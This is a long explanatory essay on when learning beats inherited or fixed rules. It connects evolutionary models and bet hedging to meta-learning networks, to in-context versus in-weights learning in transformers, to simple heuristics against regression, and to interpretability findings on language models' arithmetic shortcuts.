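A general method for handling many tasks is useful only if the system has time to find out which task it faces. Biologists approach this by asking when conditions change. According to *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994), the behavioural ecologist David Stephens concluded in 1991 that the advantage of learning lies in dealing with events that change between generations but are regular within one.

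| | Regular within a life | Irregular within a life |
|---|---|---|
| **Same in every generation** | An inherited response is already right | An inherited response to average conditions does best |
| **Different between generations** | Learning pays | Experience goes out of date too fast to help |

For example, if red berries are always the safe ones, an animal can inherit a taste for red. If the safe colour changes between generations but not within a lifetime, an inherited taste will often be wrong, and the animal can instead learn the safe colour for life from a few cautious bites. If the safe colour changes at random from one meal to the next, what the animal learns at one meal won't help it choose the next.

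Learning also requires reliable experience. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, stress that reliability and certainty interact. Suppose red is safe in 80% of generations, and one bite correctly identifies the safe colour 70% of the time. If the bite suggests blue, red is still more likely to be safe, with a probability of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. When both mistakes are equally serious, a single cue should change the animal's choice only if it is more reliable than the inherited guess.

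Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that "change" means different things in different models. The winter forager's conditions switch many times within one life, so its environment doesn't fit neatly into either row of the table. This may partly explain why Higginson and colleagues disagreed with Stephens about which rates of change favour learning.

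### A life too short for learning

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, used a gambling game to study when an artificial network should learn. In each episode, the player repeatedly chooses between two arms, like those of two slot machines. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a random amount with mean *μ*, which is fixed within an episode but varies between episodes. Across episodes, *μ* averages −1, so a player that knows nothing else should choose the arm that pays 0.

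Three quantities determine whether to try the uncertain arm:

- **Task spread:** how much *μ* varies between episodes
- **Noise:** how much the payments vary around *μ* within an episode
- **Lifetime, *T*:** the number of choices in an episode

Lange and Sprekeler assume that the player tries the uncertain arm *n* times, estimates *μ*, and then keeps to whichever arm looks better. Its expected total is

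−*n* + (*T* − *n*) × E[*μ* × P(estimate of *μ* is above 0)].

The first term is the average loss from the trials. The second is what the player gains in the rest of its life by switching to the uncertain arm when that arm looks good. A player that never tries the arm gets exactly 0. The formula gives these results for some illustrative values, with spread and noise as standard deviations:

| Task spread | Noise | Lifetime | Chance that the uncertain arm is better | Best number of trials | Expected gain |
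|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.04% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 100 | 37% | 13 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 37% | 1 | 2.9 |

In the first row, learning is pointless because the safe arm is nearly always better. In the second, a player that knew *μ* from the start would gain 7.6 on average, but learning *μ* takes so many trials that too little of the player's life remains to benefit from it. Both players should therefore follow the same fixed rule. A longer life or less noise would make learning worthwhile for the second player but not for the first.

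The cost-of-cognition models can explain the second player's rule without a penalty for brain tissue or computation, because the player gives up reward from the safe arm in order to learn. Some biologists see a similar limit on plasticity during development. Plasticity is the ability of one genotype to produce different traits or behaviours in response to cues. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* suggests that plasticity might end late in development because too little time remains for an organism to revise its estimate and develop differently.

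The boundary between learning and not learning is sharp. With a spread of 3 and noise of 15, the best number of trials jumps from 0 to 4 when the lifetime increases from 39 to 40. One or two noisy trials rarely provide enough evidence to justify switching arms, so they lose reward for almost no benefit.

### Networks that learn not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler then used gradient descent to train recurrent networks on the game. The networks' internal activity carries information from one choice to the next, so they can learn during an episode without changing their parameters. Each network received its previous choice, the resulting reward, and a signal of how much of the episode had passed.

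The networks behaved as the formula predicts. Where learning was worthwhile, they tried the uncertain arm and then settled on the better one. Elsewhere, they always chose the safe arm, even in episodes where the uncertain arm was better. As lifetimes grew longer, the networks learned in a wider range of conditions. Gradient descent can therefore produce a fixed rule in a network that is able to learn, even when training does not penalize computation.

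Close to the boundary, the outcome also depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting parameters in conditions where learning was slightly better than the fixed choice. The networks fell into two groups, one that never tried the uncertain arm and one that explored and learned. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy.

The split fits the problem, because learning and never exploring each yield more reward than the strategies between them. Once a network starts to abandon exploration, every small step back may therefore reduce its reward. A theory that identifies only the best strategy would miss this group of networks. Training one network near such a boundary would also be a risky way to infer what the environment favours.

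Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, found a similar result with natural selection. They simulated populations of 1,000 foragers, each with a ten-node network that predicted food quality from a cue such as smell. Foragers could spend the first part of life learning instead of eating, and the relation between cue and quality could change between generations.

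When this relation changed greatly in every generation, foragers that couldn't learn did no better than random choice. When it changed slightly once every 100 generations, selection kept their inherited preferences up to date. These foragers chose about as well as learners and collected more food because they spent no time learning. Shortening life from 500 steps to 50 also made learning less likely to evolve, since each step of learning took up 2% of the shorter life.

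Both projects gave learning some help at the start, without which it might never have got started. In the simulated populations, a randomly wired network gained nothing from learning, so selection could remove the learning period before the network could use it. Kozielska and Weissing therefore fixed the period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations. Lange and Sprekeler initially gave their networks a bonus for behaving randomly and gradually removed it, which they found important for training.

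### Longer lives, wider searches

Lange and Sprekeler also tested a six-by-six maze with three kinds of reward. The smallest was always in the same place, the middle one could be in any of 5 places, and the largest could be in any of 11. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to its starting point and could go back for more.

Agents with short lives walked repeatedly to the small, certain reward. Those with somewhat longer lives searched for the medium one, and those with the longest lives searched for the largest. Once an agent had found the largest reward, it took a shorter route on later trips. Near the end of an episode, when it no longer had time to reach the largest reward, it went for the small one instead.

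These agents did worse when their lifetime in testing differed from the one in training. An agent trained for a short lifetime still ignored rewards that it had time to find in a longer one. An agent trained for a long lifetime could spend too much of a short one exploring. This qualifies the fifth prediction, that fixed rules fail when conditions change. A learning strategy can fail then too, because training fits it to particular conditions, including the time available.

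### Storing the answer or reading the prompt

Transformers can also rely on either stored answers or current information. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares in-weights learning to genetic evolution and in-context learning to plasticity. Its biological example is the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows a protective helmet and tail spine if it detects chemicals from predators. A flea with the same genes that doesn't detect these chemicals saves energy by not growing the defenses.

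Ku and colleagues tested the prediction that change favours learning when cues are reliable. In two tasks, they varied how stable the environment was and how reliable the cues were.

In the first, the transformer received ten points on a wave and had to predict another. Random noise in the ten points made them a less reliable cue. Ku and colleagues controlled how fast the wave's height and horizontal position changed between training steps.

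The second task used Omniglot, a collection of images of 1,623 different handwritten characters. Each character had a hidden label of 0 or 1. The transformer saw two labelled examples and had to label a third image, which showed the same character as one of the examples. It could copy the label from the matching example or recall it from its parameters. Ku and colleagues made the cue less reliable by mislabelling some of the examples, and made the environment less stable by changing the hidden labels during training.

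They tested whether a model relied on its context or its weights by giving it examples that contradicted the current training environment. A model that followed the examples was using its context. They ran each of the 273 combinations of settings three times, for 819 runs in total.

The main results match the evolutionary prediction. In stable environments, models tended to store the task in their weights, and in the wave task this tendency rose steeply as the environment approached complete stability. In unstable environments with reliable cues, they relied on the examples.

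A rough calculation shows why even moderate instability is enough to favour context in Omniglot. Each training step contained 128 episodes, so if every character was equally likely to come up, a given one was the query about once every 13 steps. Stability ranges from 0, where each label is random at every step, to 1, where labels never change. At a stability of 0.95, the label from a character's previous appearance would still be right only about 76% of the time, so examples in the context are the better guide if they are right more often than that.

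The wave task is harder to interpret. Ku and colleagues made it more stable by mixing more of the previous wave into each new one, which also averages out differences between waves. At a stability of 0.8, the spread of heights and positions is a third of what it is at 0. A single stored wave is then a fairly good guess for all of them. Part of the shift toward weights may therefore come from the tasks becoming more alike rather than from slower change.

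### When both strategies work equally well

On Omniglot, transformers still preferred to copy labels from context when the examples were perfectly reliable and the hidden labels never changed. Biologists, by contrast, expect selection to remove plasticity in such a stable world because maintaining it has a cost. Ku and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may have almost no maintenance cost for a transformer, or that the cost of learning to memorize the labels may be too high.

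The inequality between benefit and cost allows a model either to copy labels from its examples or to memorize them. A transformer does the same arithmetic whether or not it uses its examples, so using them adds nothing to the loss. If the examples are always right, copying them can also bring the loss close to zero, which leaves almost no gradient for memorizing labels. Neither strategy has an advantage in benefit or upkeep, and whichever the model learns first can persist.

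The tie disappears if the examples are right only 95% of the time. A model that relies only on the examples then has a loss of at least 0.20 per question, while one that knows every label can get close to zero. Memorizing the labels therefore reduces the loss, though the model may still take a long time to do it.

### Which strategy comes first

Ku and colleagues measured this acquisition cost with **prequential codelength**, which adds up a learner's errors over the whole of training:

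codelength = −Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ; *θ*ₜ₋₁),

where *θ*ₜ₋₁ stands for the parameters before the model has trained on example *t*. A strategy that the model learns quickly has a low total. For instance, if the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01 after 1,000 of 50,000 steps, the total is about 1,200. If the same fall takes 20,000 steps, the total is about 14,100, though both models end up equally good.

They measured how hard each strategy was to acquire in an environment where only that strategy worked. For in-context learning, the task changed at every step and the examples were perfect. For in-weights learning, the task never changed and the examples were poor or useless. In-context learning was easier to acquire in Omniglot, because the model only has to match two images and copy a label instead of memorizing 1,623 labels. In-weights learning was easier to acquire in the wave task, because storing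 one wave is simpler than learning a procedure for fitting any wave.

This matched the order in which the strategies appeared. In a stable Omniglot environment, models relied first on context and later on their weights. In the wave task at a stability of 0.8, the order was reversed.

A test that changes the acquisition cost is more convincing than this match. Ku and colleagues reduced the number of kinds of character from 1,623 to 100, while keeping stability at 0.999 and the examples 95% reliable. Seeing every kind at least once takes roughly 12,000 episodes with the full set and about 460 with the smaller one. The models relied on context throughout training with 1,623 kinds but began by relying on their weights with 100, as the cost explanation predicts.

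The full-set result also shows that a trained model can fall well short of the best strategy. At this stability, a model that perfectly remembered each character's previous label would be right more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for one that used the examples. The models still used the examples, so the difficulty of memorizing probably mattered more than the final accuracy of each strategy.

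It is less clear why the models with 100 characters later switched to context, the less reliable source. The training schedule may be responsible. Ku and colleagues gradually reduced the size of the parameter updates, which fell below 2.5% of their peak in the last tenth of training. The average label changed two or three times during those 5,000 steps, so the weights may have been changing too slowly to keep up. If so, the switch happened because the developers slowed gradient descent, the counterpart of evolution, while the environment kept changing as before.

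How hard each strategy is to learn also depends on the learner. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares transformers on Omniglot with fixed labels. Models that reused the same layers, or had gained layers during training, relied on context more than ordinary models of the same effective depth. In the models that reused layers, this could weaken in-weights learning. Two networks with the same data and loss can therefore favour different strategies.

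### Genetic assimilation and fading in-context learning

Ku and colleagues compare the shift from context to weights with **genetic assimilation**, in which a trait that once needed an environmental cue begins to appear without it. In the 1950s, the biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which caused some to develop wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred from the flies that responded, and after repeated selection some descendants developed such wings without the heat.

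In-context learning can fade similarly when a model memorizes the answers and stops responding to the examples. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) explains that this can happen only if the model can memorize the answers. The transformers in that paper trained on about 400 million different sets of labels, too many to memorize, so they had to keep using context.

Biologists often explain the loss of plasticity partly by its upkeep, which needn't play any part in a transformer. A transformer can become more accurate by ignoring the examples in its input if those examples are sometimes wrong and its stored answers are right. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found a related pattern in language models during further training on new data. In-context learning faded quickly when the examples in the input were chosen at random, because such examples are often irrelevant to the question and the model gains little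 by using them.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers an explanation without two competing strategies. Turnbull and Simon studied the regression task of Raventós and colleagues with kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features instead of learning their own. As the amount of data grew, these machines first learned the average training task, then came close to the general method, and finally memorized the individual tasks.

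According to Turnbull and Simon, the general method is roughly a simplified version of the memorizing one. A learner that picks up simple patterns before complicated ones will therefore handle new tasks for a while, then lose that ability as it fits the remaining details. In their account, generalization is a form of underfitting, in which the model stops before learning everything that would improve its performance on the training data.

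The theory predicts that removing the more complicated statistical patterns from the training tasks will delay memorization, even if the number of tasks stays the same. Turnbull and Simon found a substantial delay in transformers, which do learn their own features. This supports their account in the case of regression, but the account may not apply to Omniglot, where copying a label from an example is not obviously a simpler version of remembering it.

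### Developers decide how long a life lasts

An animal's lifespan evolves along with its behaviour and also depends on predators, disease and food. In training, developers decide when an episode ends, which can determine whether exploration is worthwhile.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on games and a simulated shopping site. Their method treated up to three attempts at the same task as one episode, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt as a separate episode. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, which it could read during the next attempt. Its parameters didn't change between attempts.

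The method gives an early action credit for rewards in later attempts:

credit = reward in this attempt + 0.6 × reward in the next + 0.36 × reward in the one after.

Suppose that testing an uncertain move lowers the expected reward of the first attempt by 0.10 but raises that of the second by 0.30. Training discourages the test if the attempts are separate. If they are linked, with the second attempt's gain weighted by 0.6, the test has a net value of −0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = +0.08, so training encourages it.

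Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, success rates were 11 percentage points higher in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 points higher in MineSweeper, and 19 points higher on the shopping site. Jiang and colleagues used the same number of attempts per parameter update in both methods, so the improvement didn't come from more practice. It depended on letting the model retry the same task, which a user may not always allow.

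*MAGE* (2026) similarly links several episodes into a "meta-episode" and keeps the task or opponent the same throughout. In Stephens's terms, the developers make conditions regular within a life and different between lives. A model trained this way may learn because its developers built an environment that rewards learning, so its learning is weak evidence about what ordinary training would produce.

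### Shuffled data has no generations

Ku and colleagues let the task drift from one training step to the next, as an environment might drift between generations. In ordinary pretraining, however, developers shuffle the data, so a document from 2010 can appear beside one from 2025, and the mixture of tasks stays roughly the same throughout training.

The closest counterpart to change between generations is therefore variation between documents or episodes, such as the spread of tasks in Lange and Sprekeler's game. The capital of France is the same in nearly every document, so a model can store it in its weights. The name of a story's main character differs between stories but usually stays the same within one, so the model has to take it from context. Stephens's table still applies if "generation" means a separate document or episode.

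Predictions about the speed of change don't carry over as easily. Kozielska and Weissing's foragers could do without learning if the environment changed slowly enough for selection to keep up. When training data is shuffled, gradient descent doesn't encounter changes in the order they happened. If half the documents support one answer and half another, the model has to store both or learn cues that distinguish them, whether the answer changed once in history or a hundred times.

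Drift returns when the order of the data matters. For example, developers may continue training a model on newer documents, and in reinforcement learning, the situations a model encounters change as it improves. Ku and colleagues' experiments are a better guide to these cases than to a single training run on shuffled data.

### Good and bad generations

Risk also affects evolution and reinforcement learning differently. Suppose a risky strategy leaves 2 offspring per parent in a good generation and 0.4 in a bad one. If good and bad generations are equally likely, the average is 1.2. A safe strategy always leaves 1.05.

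The risky strategy has the higher average growth factor but ends up with the smaller population, because growth factors multiply from one generation to the next. One good and one bad generation together multiply its population by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Its growth factor per generation is therefore √0.8, or about 0.89, which is the **geometric mean** of 2 and 0.4. After ten good and ten bad generations, the risky population has shrunk to about a tenth of its original size, while the safe one has grown 2.65-fold.

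Lo and Zhang (2021), in *The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory*, show that when everyone with the same behaviour shares the same luck, selection favours the behaviour with the highest geometric mean growth, or equivalently the highest average log growth. If each parent's luck is independent, good and bad outcomes average out within each generation, so a large risky population grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation and beats the safe one.

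When the members of a lineage share a risk, the lineage can grow faster if some of them take it than if all play safe. If about a quarter take it, the lineage grows by a factor of about 1.07 per generation. Biologists call this mix of behaviours **bet hedging**. In Lo and Zhang's example, animals build shelters either by a river, where they leave offspring only in sunny generations, or on a plateau, where they leave offspring only in rainy ones. If 70% of generations are sunny, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 70% of its members build by the river. If all of them build there, the lineage dies out in the first rainy generation.

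Reinforcement learning normally maximizes expected reward, which is an ordinary average over episodes. If the payoffs of 2, 0.4 and 1.05 are rewards, training favours the risky strategy. A bad episode lowers the average but doesn't reduce the number of later episodes in which the policy can earn rewards. The trained model should also build by the river every time, since that succeeds in 70% of episodes, compared with 58% if it matches the odds.

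A prediction of cautious heuristics applies to a trained network only if the reason for the caution also applies. The winter forager is pessimistic because eating too little is worse than eating too much, and a network rewarded for surviving the winter should learn the same pessimism. Caution can also evolve because a bad year could wipe out a whole lineage, but maximizing expected reward gives a network no equivalent reason to be cautious. Developers could add one by rewarding the logarithm of the payoff, which makes the safe strategy better.

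Pretraining is closer to evolution in this respect. Its usual loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so minimizing the loss maximizes the geometric mean of those probabilities. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, while another always gives it 0.4. The first has a higher ordinary average (0.5 against 0.4) but a lower geometric mean (0.3 against 0.4), so pretraining favours the second.

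The best prediction under this loss is also a kind of bet hedging. If a sentence about the weather continues with "sunny" 70% of the time and "rainy" 30% of the time, the model should assign those probabilities. Hedging predictions in this way is different from acting cautiously. A model can assign well-calibrated probabilities to a reckless character's next move, and the loss doesn't depend on what would happen if someone made that move.

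Later reinforcement learning can remove the hedging, because choosing the best option every time maximises expected reward. Training on several linked attempts at a task can make variety useful again. If one approach works on 70% of tasks and another works only on the remaining 30%, repeating the first never solves more than 70%, while trying the second after a failure solves all of them. Jiang and colleagues found that in MineSweeper, a model trained on linked attempts kept more of its original variety of moves than one trained on separate attempts, and won more often.

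## Rules of thumb that win without being cheaper

In most of the comparisons so far, sophisticated strategies lost because of what it takes to build, run or acquire them. Some psychologists argue that a simple rule can win even if calculation takes no effort, because it predicts better. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) calls this a **less-is-more effect**, in contrast to the usual view that rules of thumb sacrifice some accuracy to save effort. The winter bird's reserve rule only came close to Bayesian updating, but the rules the paper describes can outperform methods that use more information.

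### Deciding by one cue

Their main example is take-the-best, which checks cues in order of validity and chooses between two options by the first cue that separates them. A cue's validity is how often it is right when it separates two options.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) applies the rule to predicting which of two American cities has more homeless people per million residents. The most valid cue is rent control, which is right in 90% of the pairs where only one city has it. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans had rent control, so the rule moves on to the second cue, a low rate of vacant housing. This correctly favours Chicago, which had 6,618 homeless people per million against 2,671 in New Orleans. When Chicago is compared with New York, which had rent control, the rule stops at the first cue and wrongly picks New York, which had 5,024.

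Despite such mistakes, take-the-best predicted homelessness in new cities better than multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue and adds up the weighted cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton report the same result on average across 20 prediction problems, although take-the-best looked up only 2.4 cues per decision to regression's 7.7. Regression fitted the training data better but predicted new cases worse. However, *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) describes the original comparison on these problems as a tie between take-the-best and logistic regression, so the rule's lead may depend on which kind of regression it is compared with.

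Researchers have also compared take-the-best with a small neural network trained by gradient descent at judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. In the first comparison, the rule did at least as well as the network when training covered up to 40% of the cities, but worse when it covered more. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, that comparison included the training cities in the test, which favoured methods that overfit. In a reanalysis that tested only new cases, take-the-best was more accurate than its rivals at every sample size.

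An even simpler rule, 1/*N*, divides money equally among *N* investments. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a test of this rule against 14 optimizing methods on seven investment problems. The optimizing methods used ten years of past data, while 1/*N* used none. The rule ranked first of the 15 on risk-adjusted returns, second on how little trading it required, and fifth on another measure of return relative to risk.

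The optimizers may have struggled because they had to estimate many quantities from little data. To divide money among 25 funds, the standard optimizing method must estimate 25 average returns, plus 325 numbers describing how much the returns vary and move together. Ten years of data contain only 120 monthly returns for each fund, so many of those estimates will be poor.

### Bias, variance and noise

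Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

**Bias** is the difference between the truth and the method's average prediction over many possible training samples. **Variance** is how much the method's predictions change from one sample to another. **Noise** is the randomness in the outcomes themselves, which no method can predict.

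Suppose each of two birds has to predict how many insects it will find in an hour at a patch. The true average is 12, with a variance of 36 from hour to hour. One bird inherits a fixed guess of 10. The other averages what it found on its earlier visits.

| Prediction | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 40 |
| Average of 4 visits | 0 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
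| Average of 9 visits | 0 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Average of 36 visits | 0 | 1 | 36 | 37 |

After four visits, the fixed guess is better even though it is always 2 too low, because a few lucky or unlucky hours can mislead the bird that relies on experience. After more than nine visits, experience is better. Neither result depends on how much energy the birds need to remember their visits or calculate an average.

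The same thing happens with more complicated predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton simulated temperatures that followed a cubic curve over the year and fitted other curves to samples of 30 noisy readings. Although a quadratic curve is too simple to match the true pattern, it predicted better than a tenth-degree curve, which could match the pattern exactly but also fitted the noise.

Take-the-best keeps variance low by judging each cue on its own. A more careful version recalculates each cue's validity after taking the earlier cues into account, which fits known data better but requires more estimates from the same sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the two in two artificial environments where take-the-best had no bias. Take-the-best won in one and lost in the other, and variance accounted for almost all of the difference both times. A simple rule therefore doesn't always have the lower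 variance, and knowing that a rule has no bias in an environment isn't enough to predict whether it will win there.

### Is ignoring information ever best?

Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules can beat regression, but deny that ignoring information makes them good. In the insect example, a third bird could combine the inherited guess with its own experience. After four visits, if it weights its experience at 31% and the guess of 10 at 69%, its total error is about 38.8, lower than either of the other birds'. After 36 visits, the best weight on experience is 80%, and the error is 36.8.

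In Bayesian terms, the inherited guess is a prior, and its weight reflects the prior's strength. A bird with an infinitely strong prior always predicts 10, while one with an infinitely weak prior relies only on experience. The best prediction lies between these extremes.

Tallying and take-the-best, as mentioned earlier, lie at the infinitely strong end of such a range. To derive tallying, Parpart and colleagues began with ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights *w* that minimize

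squared prediction error + *θ* × (sum of squared weights).

The penalty has the same form as the weight decay that developers use in neural networks, and a larger *θ* corresponds to a stronger prior. Parpart and colleagues also assumed that the direction of each cue is known, for example that a higher league position never makes a football team less likely to win. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink toward zero and their ratios approach one. Only the weights' relative sizes affect which option gets the higher total, so in the limit the method becomes tallying, which counts the cues favoring each option.

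They derived take-the-best from a second prior, which suppresses only what the method learns about how cues overlap. When this prior is infinitely strong and the method decides by its single strongest signal, it makes the same choices as take-the-best.

They then tested priors of different strengths on the same 20 problems, and an intermediate prior predicted best in every one. Ordinary regression did better than tallying when both methods knew the cue directions in advance, which suggests that regression had lost earlier comparisons partly because it sometimes got those directions wrong. In Parpart and colleagues' test on house prices, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost after 100.

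The disagreement is partly about which methods to compare a rule of thumb with. A rule can beat a flexible method that has no prior and still lose to one with a suitable prior. But the Bayesian method's advantage is guaranteed only if its assumptions fit the environment, and an animal or a network might have the wrong assumptions.

If intermediate methods predict better, something other than accuracy has to explain why an animal would use the extreme version. Parpart and colleagues suggest that the intermediate calculation may be too difficult for a brain, in which case computational effort would matter again. Alternatively, people may already use an intermediate method that psychologists mistake for a heuristic.

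### Scarce data in weights and in context

The argument from variance can apply even to a network that isn't penalized for computation, because the argument depends on how much relevant data the network has and how much its predictions change with the particular sample it received.

Large training sets weaken the argument for behaviour stored in a network's weights. In the insect example, a million visits would reduce the variance to 0.000036, while the fixed guess would still have a squared bias of 4. Common patterns of grammar appear so often in a language model's training data that scarce data is a poor explanation for any crude rule the model applies to them. But a huge training set can contain only three sentences about a particular village, and a guess based on villages in general may then be the best the model can do when asked about it.

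In large networks, variance also doesn't always rise with size, contrary to the classical expectation that a model with more adjustable numbers will overfit more. In some experiments, error on new cases rises as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the network grows further, a pattern called **double descent**. The networks that learned modular addition instead of memorizing the sums are a related case.

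Error in these networks still divides into bias, variance and noise, but the number of parameters is a poor measure of the variance because training is more likely to reach some of the solutions that fit the data than others. The bias toward simple functions discussed earlier can act like a prior.

A model learning in context often has little data, because a prompt may contain only a handful of examples. Its weights can supply a suitable prior, so it doesn't have to fall back on a rule of thumb. The transformers trained on many regression tasks, for instance, came close to ridge regression, which lies between ordinary regression and tallying. They used all the evidence but limited how far a few examples could move their predictions.

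### When a learned method turns into a heuristic

Binz and colleagues examined what else is needed to produce a heuristic. They trained recurrent networks on many small tasks, each consisting of ten choices between two options with four numerical features. After each choice, the network received the correct answer. The importance of the features changed from task to task, so the network had to infer it from earlier choices in the same task, without changing its parameters.

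Binz and colleagues trained some networks only to predict well. For others, they added a charge to the loss:

loss = prediction error + *β* × description length of the network's parameters.

They also varied which regularities held in the network's environment. In one environment, the features always appeared in order of importance. In another, a higher value on any feature was always better. In the third, neither was true.

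| What stays the same across tasks | Network without the charge | Network with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | Leans toward one feature at first, then often combines several | Relies on the most important feature |
| Direction of each feature | Weights features fairly equally at first, then less so | Weights all features equally |
| Neither | Combines features with different weights | Combines features with different weights |

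The middle column fits the argument from scarce data. The networks behaved somewhat like heuristics when they had little experience of a task, and less so as evidence accumulated. They used a heuristic throughout only when the loss included a penalty on description length.

These heuristics therefore do depend on a penalty, but it applies to description length, not energy or time. Ordinary training doesn't include this penalty explicitly, so the result is better evidence about networks under strong pressure to be simple than about networks in general. Such pressure isn't sufficient to produce heuristics, since none appeared in the third environment. Binz and colleagues report that the great majority of people in their three experiments used heuristics in the conditions where the model predicted them.

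### Do language models weigh all the evidence?

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They separately asked each model how long each river is, to check whether its choice matched the lengths it gave.

Often it didn't, because the models' choices also depended on which river the question mentioned first, which was better known, and which had a name more closely associated with words like "longest". The order of mention had the largest effect. One model with 1.7 billion parameters was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it chose more often. For the smallest models, these superficial cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did.

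Choosing the better-known item resembles a human heuristic. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that people who picked the tennis player they had heard of predicted Wimbledon matches at least as well as the official rankings did. But those people lacked better information. The language models had it and would have been right more often if they had used their own numbers, so the advantage of simple rules when data is scarce can't explain the models' shortcuts.

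Limited computation before the answer is a more likely explanation for the shortcuts. To use its numbers, a model has to recall two of them and compare them. All ten models relied on their numbers more when they could write out their reasoning. The models with 32 billion parameters also relied on their numbers more when those numbers were reliable, but the models with 7 or 8 billion did not. All ten models were small by current standards, so the shortcuts may be weaker in the leading systems.

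Other evidence suggests that language models give some cues more weight than others. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) tested ways of predicting models' choices between drugs, policies and software products with several attributes. Counting the attributes in favour of each option scored 0.634, adding up the differences with equal weights scored 0.692, and a model fitted to earlier choices scored 0.804. The language models were therefore not simply tallying. But the comparison didn't include a one-cue rule, and a fitted model could score well even if one attribute had most of the weight.

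Recognizing a cue is also different from relying on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) changed one cue at a time, such as a source's past reliability, and measured how much the model's final judgment changed. Across 13 language models, those that could identify the same evidence relied on it to very different degrees. Asking a model which cues it recognized is therefore a poor way to find out whether it bases its judgment on one of them.

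A more direct test would be to give a language model an invented task with ten cues and vary the number of examples in the prompt. If the model relies on one cue because data is scarce, more examples should make it use the others, even without more room to reason. If it relies on one cue because it can't combine ten before it has to answer, more examples should make little difference, but letting it reason in writing should help.

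## What trained networks have been found to compute

A network's answers often don't show whether it used a rule of thumb or calculated the result, so some researchers study its internal computations. They have found mostly narrow rules in networks doing arithmetic, while game-playing networks can represent future moves and use them to choose the next one. One chess network uses both rules and lookahead, and its rules sometimes override a correct calculation.

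### How researchers infer an algorithm

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a set of numbers called **activations**. Researchers use these in three main ways to infer the network's algorithm.

**Probing** tests what information a network's activations contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as the move a chess network will make on the turn after next. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. The probe might also have learned to compute the answer itself, so researchers often train the same probe on a network with random parameters for comparison.

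**Intervening** on a network's activations tests what the network uses. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. They can also set activations to zero (ablation) or add a chosen pattern to them (steering). These experiments show cause and effect, but only for the inputs and activations the researchers tried. Steering can also make a network do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

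**Circuit tracing** follows how each part of a network's computation influences later parts, from input to output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a substitute for the model from 30 million "features", which often correspond to recognizable concepts, and then tested the substitute's predictions on the real model. They gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successful cases. Circuit tracing can therefore show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

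A network can represent a future action without having compared it with alternatives. To show that a network compares options, researchers need to find representations of at least two options and disrupt the network's representation of one option's consequences. If the network then becomes more likely to choose the other option, it was probably weighing their consequences. Disrupting the representation of the option itself is a weaker test, because suppressing one of two competing reflexes would also make the other more likely.

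### Arithmetic by many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", focusing on Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. About 200 neurons in each of its last 16 layers, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the model's performance on each type of arithmetic.

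Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. If a second rule favours answers that end in 8 and a third favours answers between 140 and 165, the first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158. The model gets the right answer although none of the rules performs the subtraction.

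Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still favoured the right answer.

The model has only 3,200 important neurons for addition, but there are about 500,000 additions in which both numbers and the answer are at most 1,000. Each rule therefore has to cover many sums, so the model hasn't simply memorized its answers. But the rules are less reliable than a general procedure. When the model got a sum wrong, plenty of rules still applied, but in total they tended to give the right answer slightly less support than when it got a sum right.

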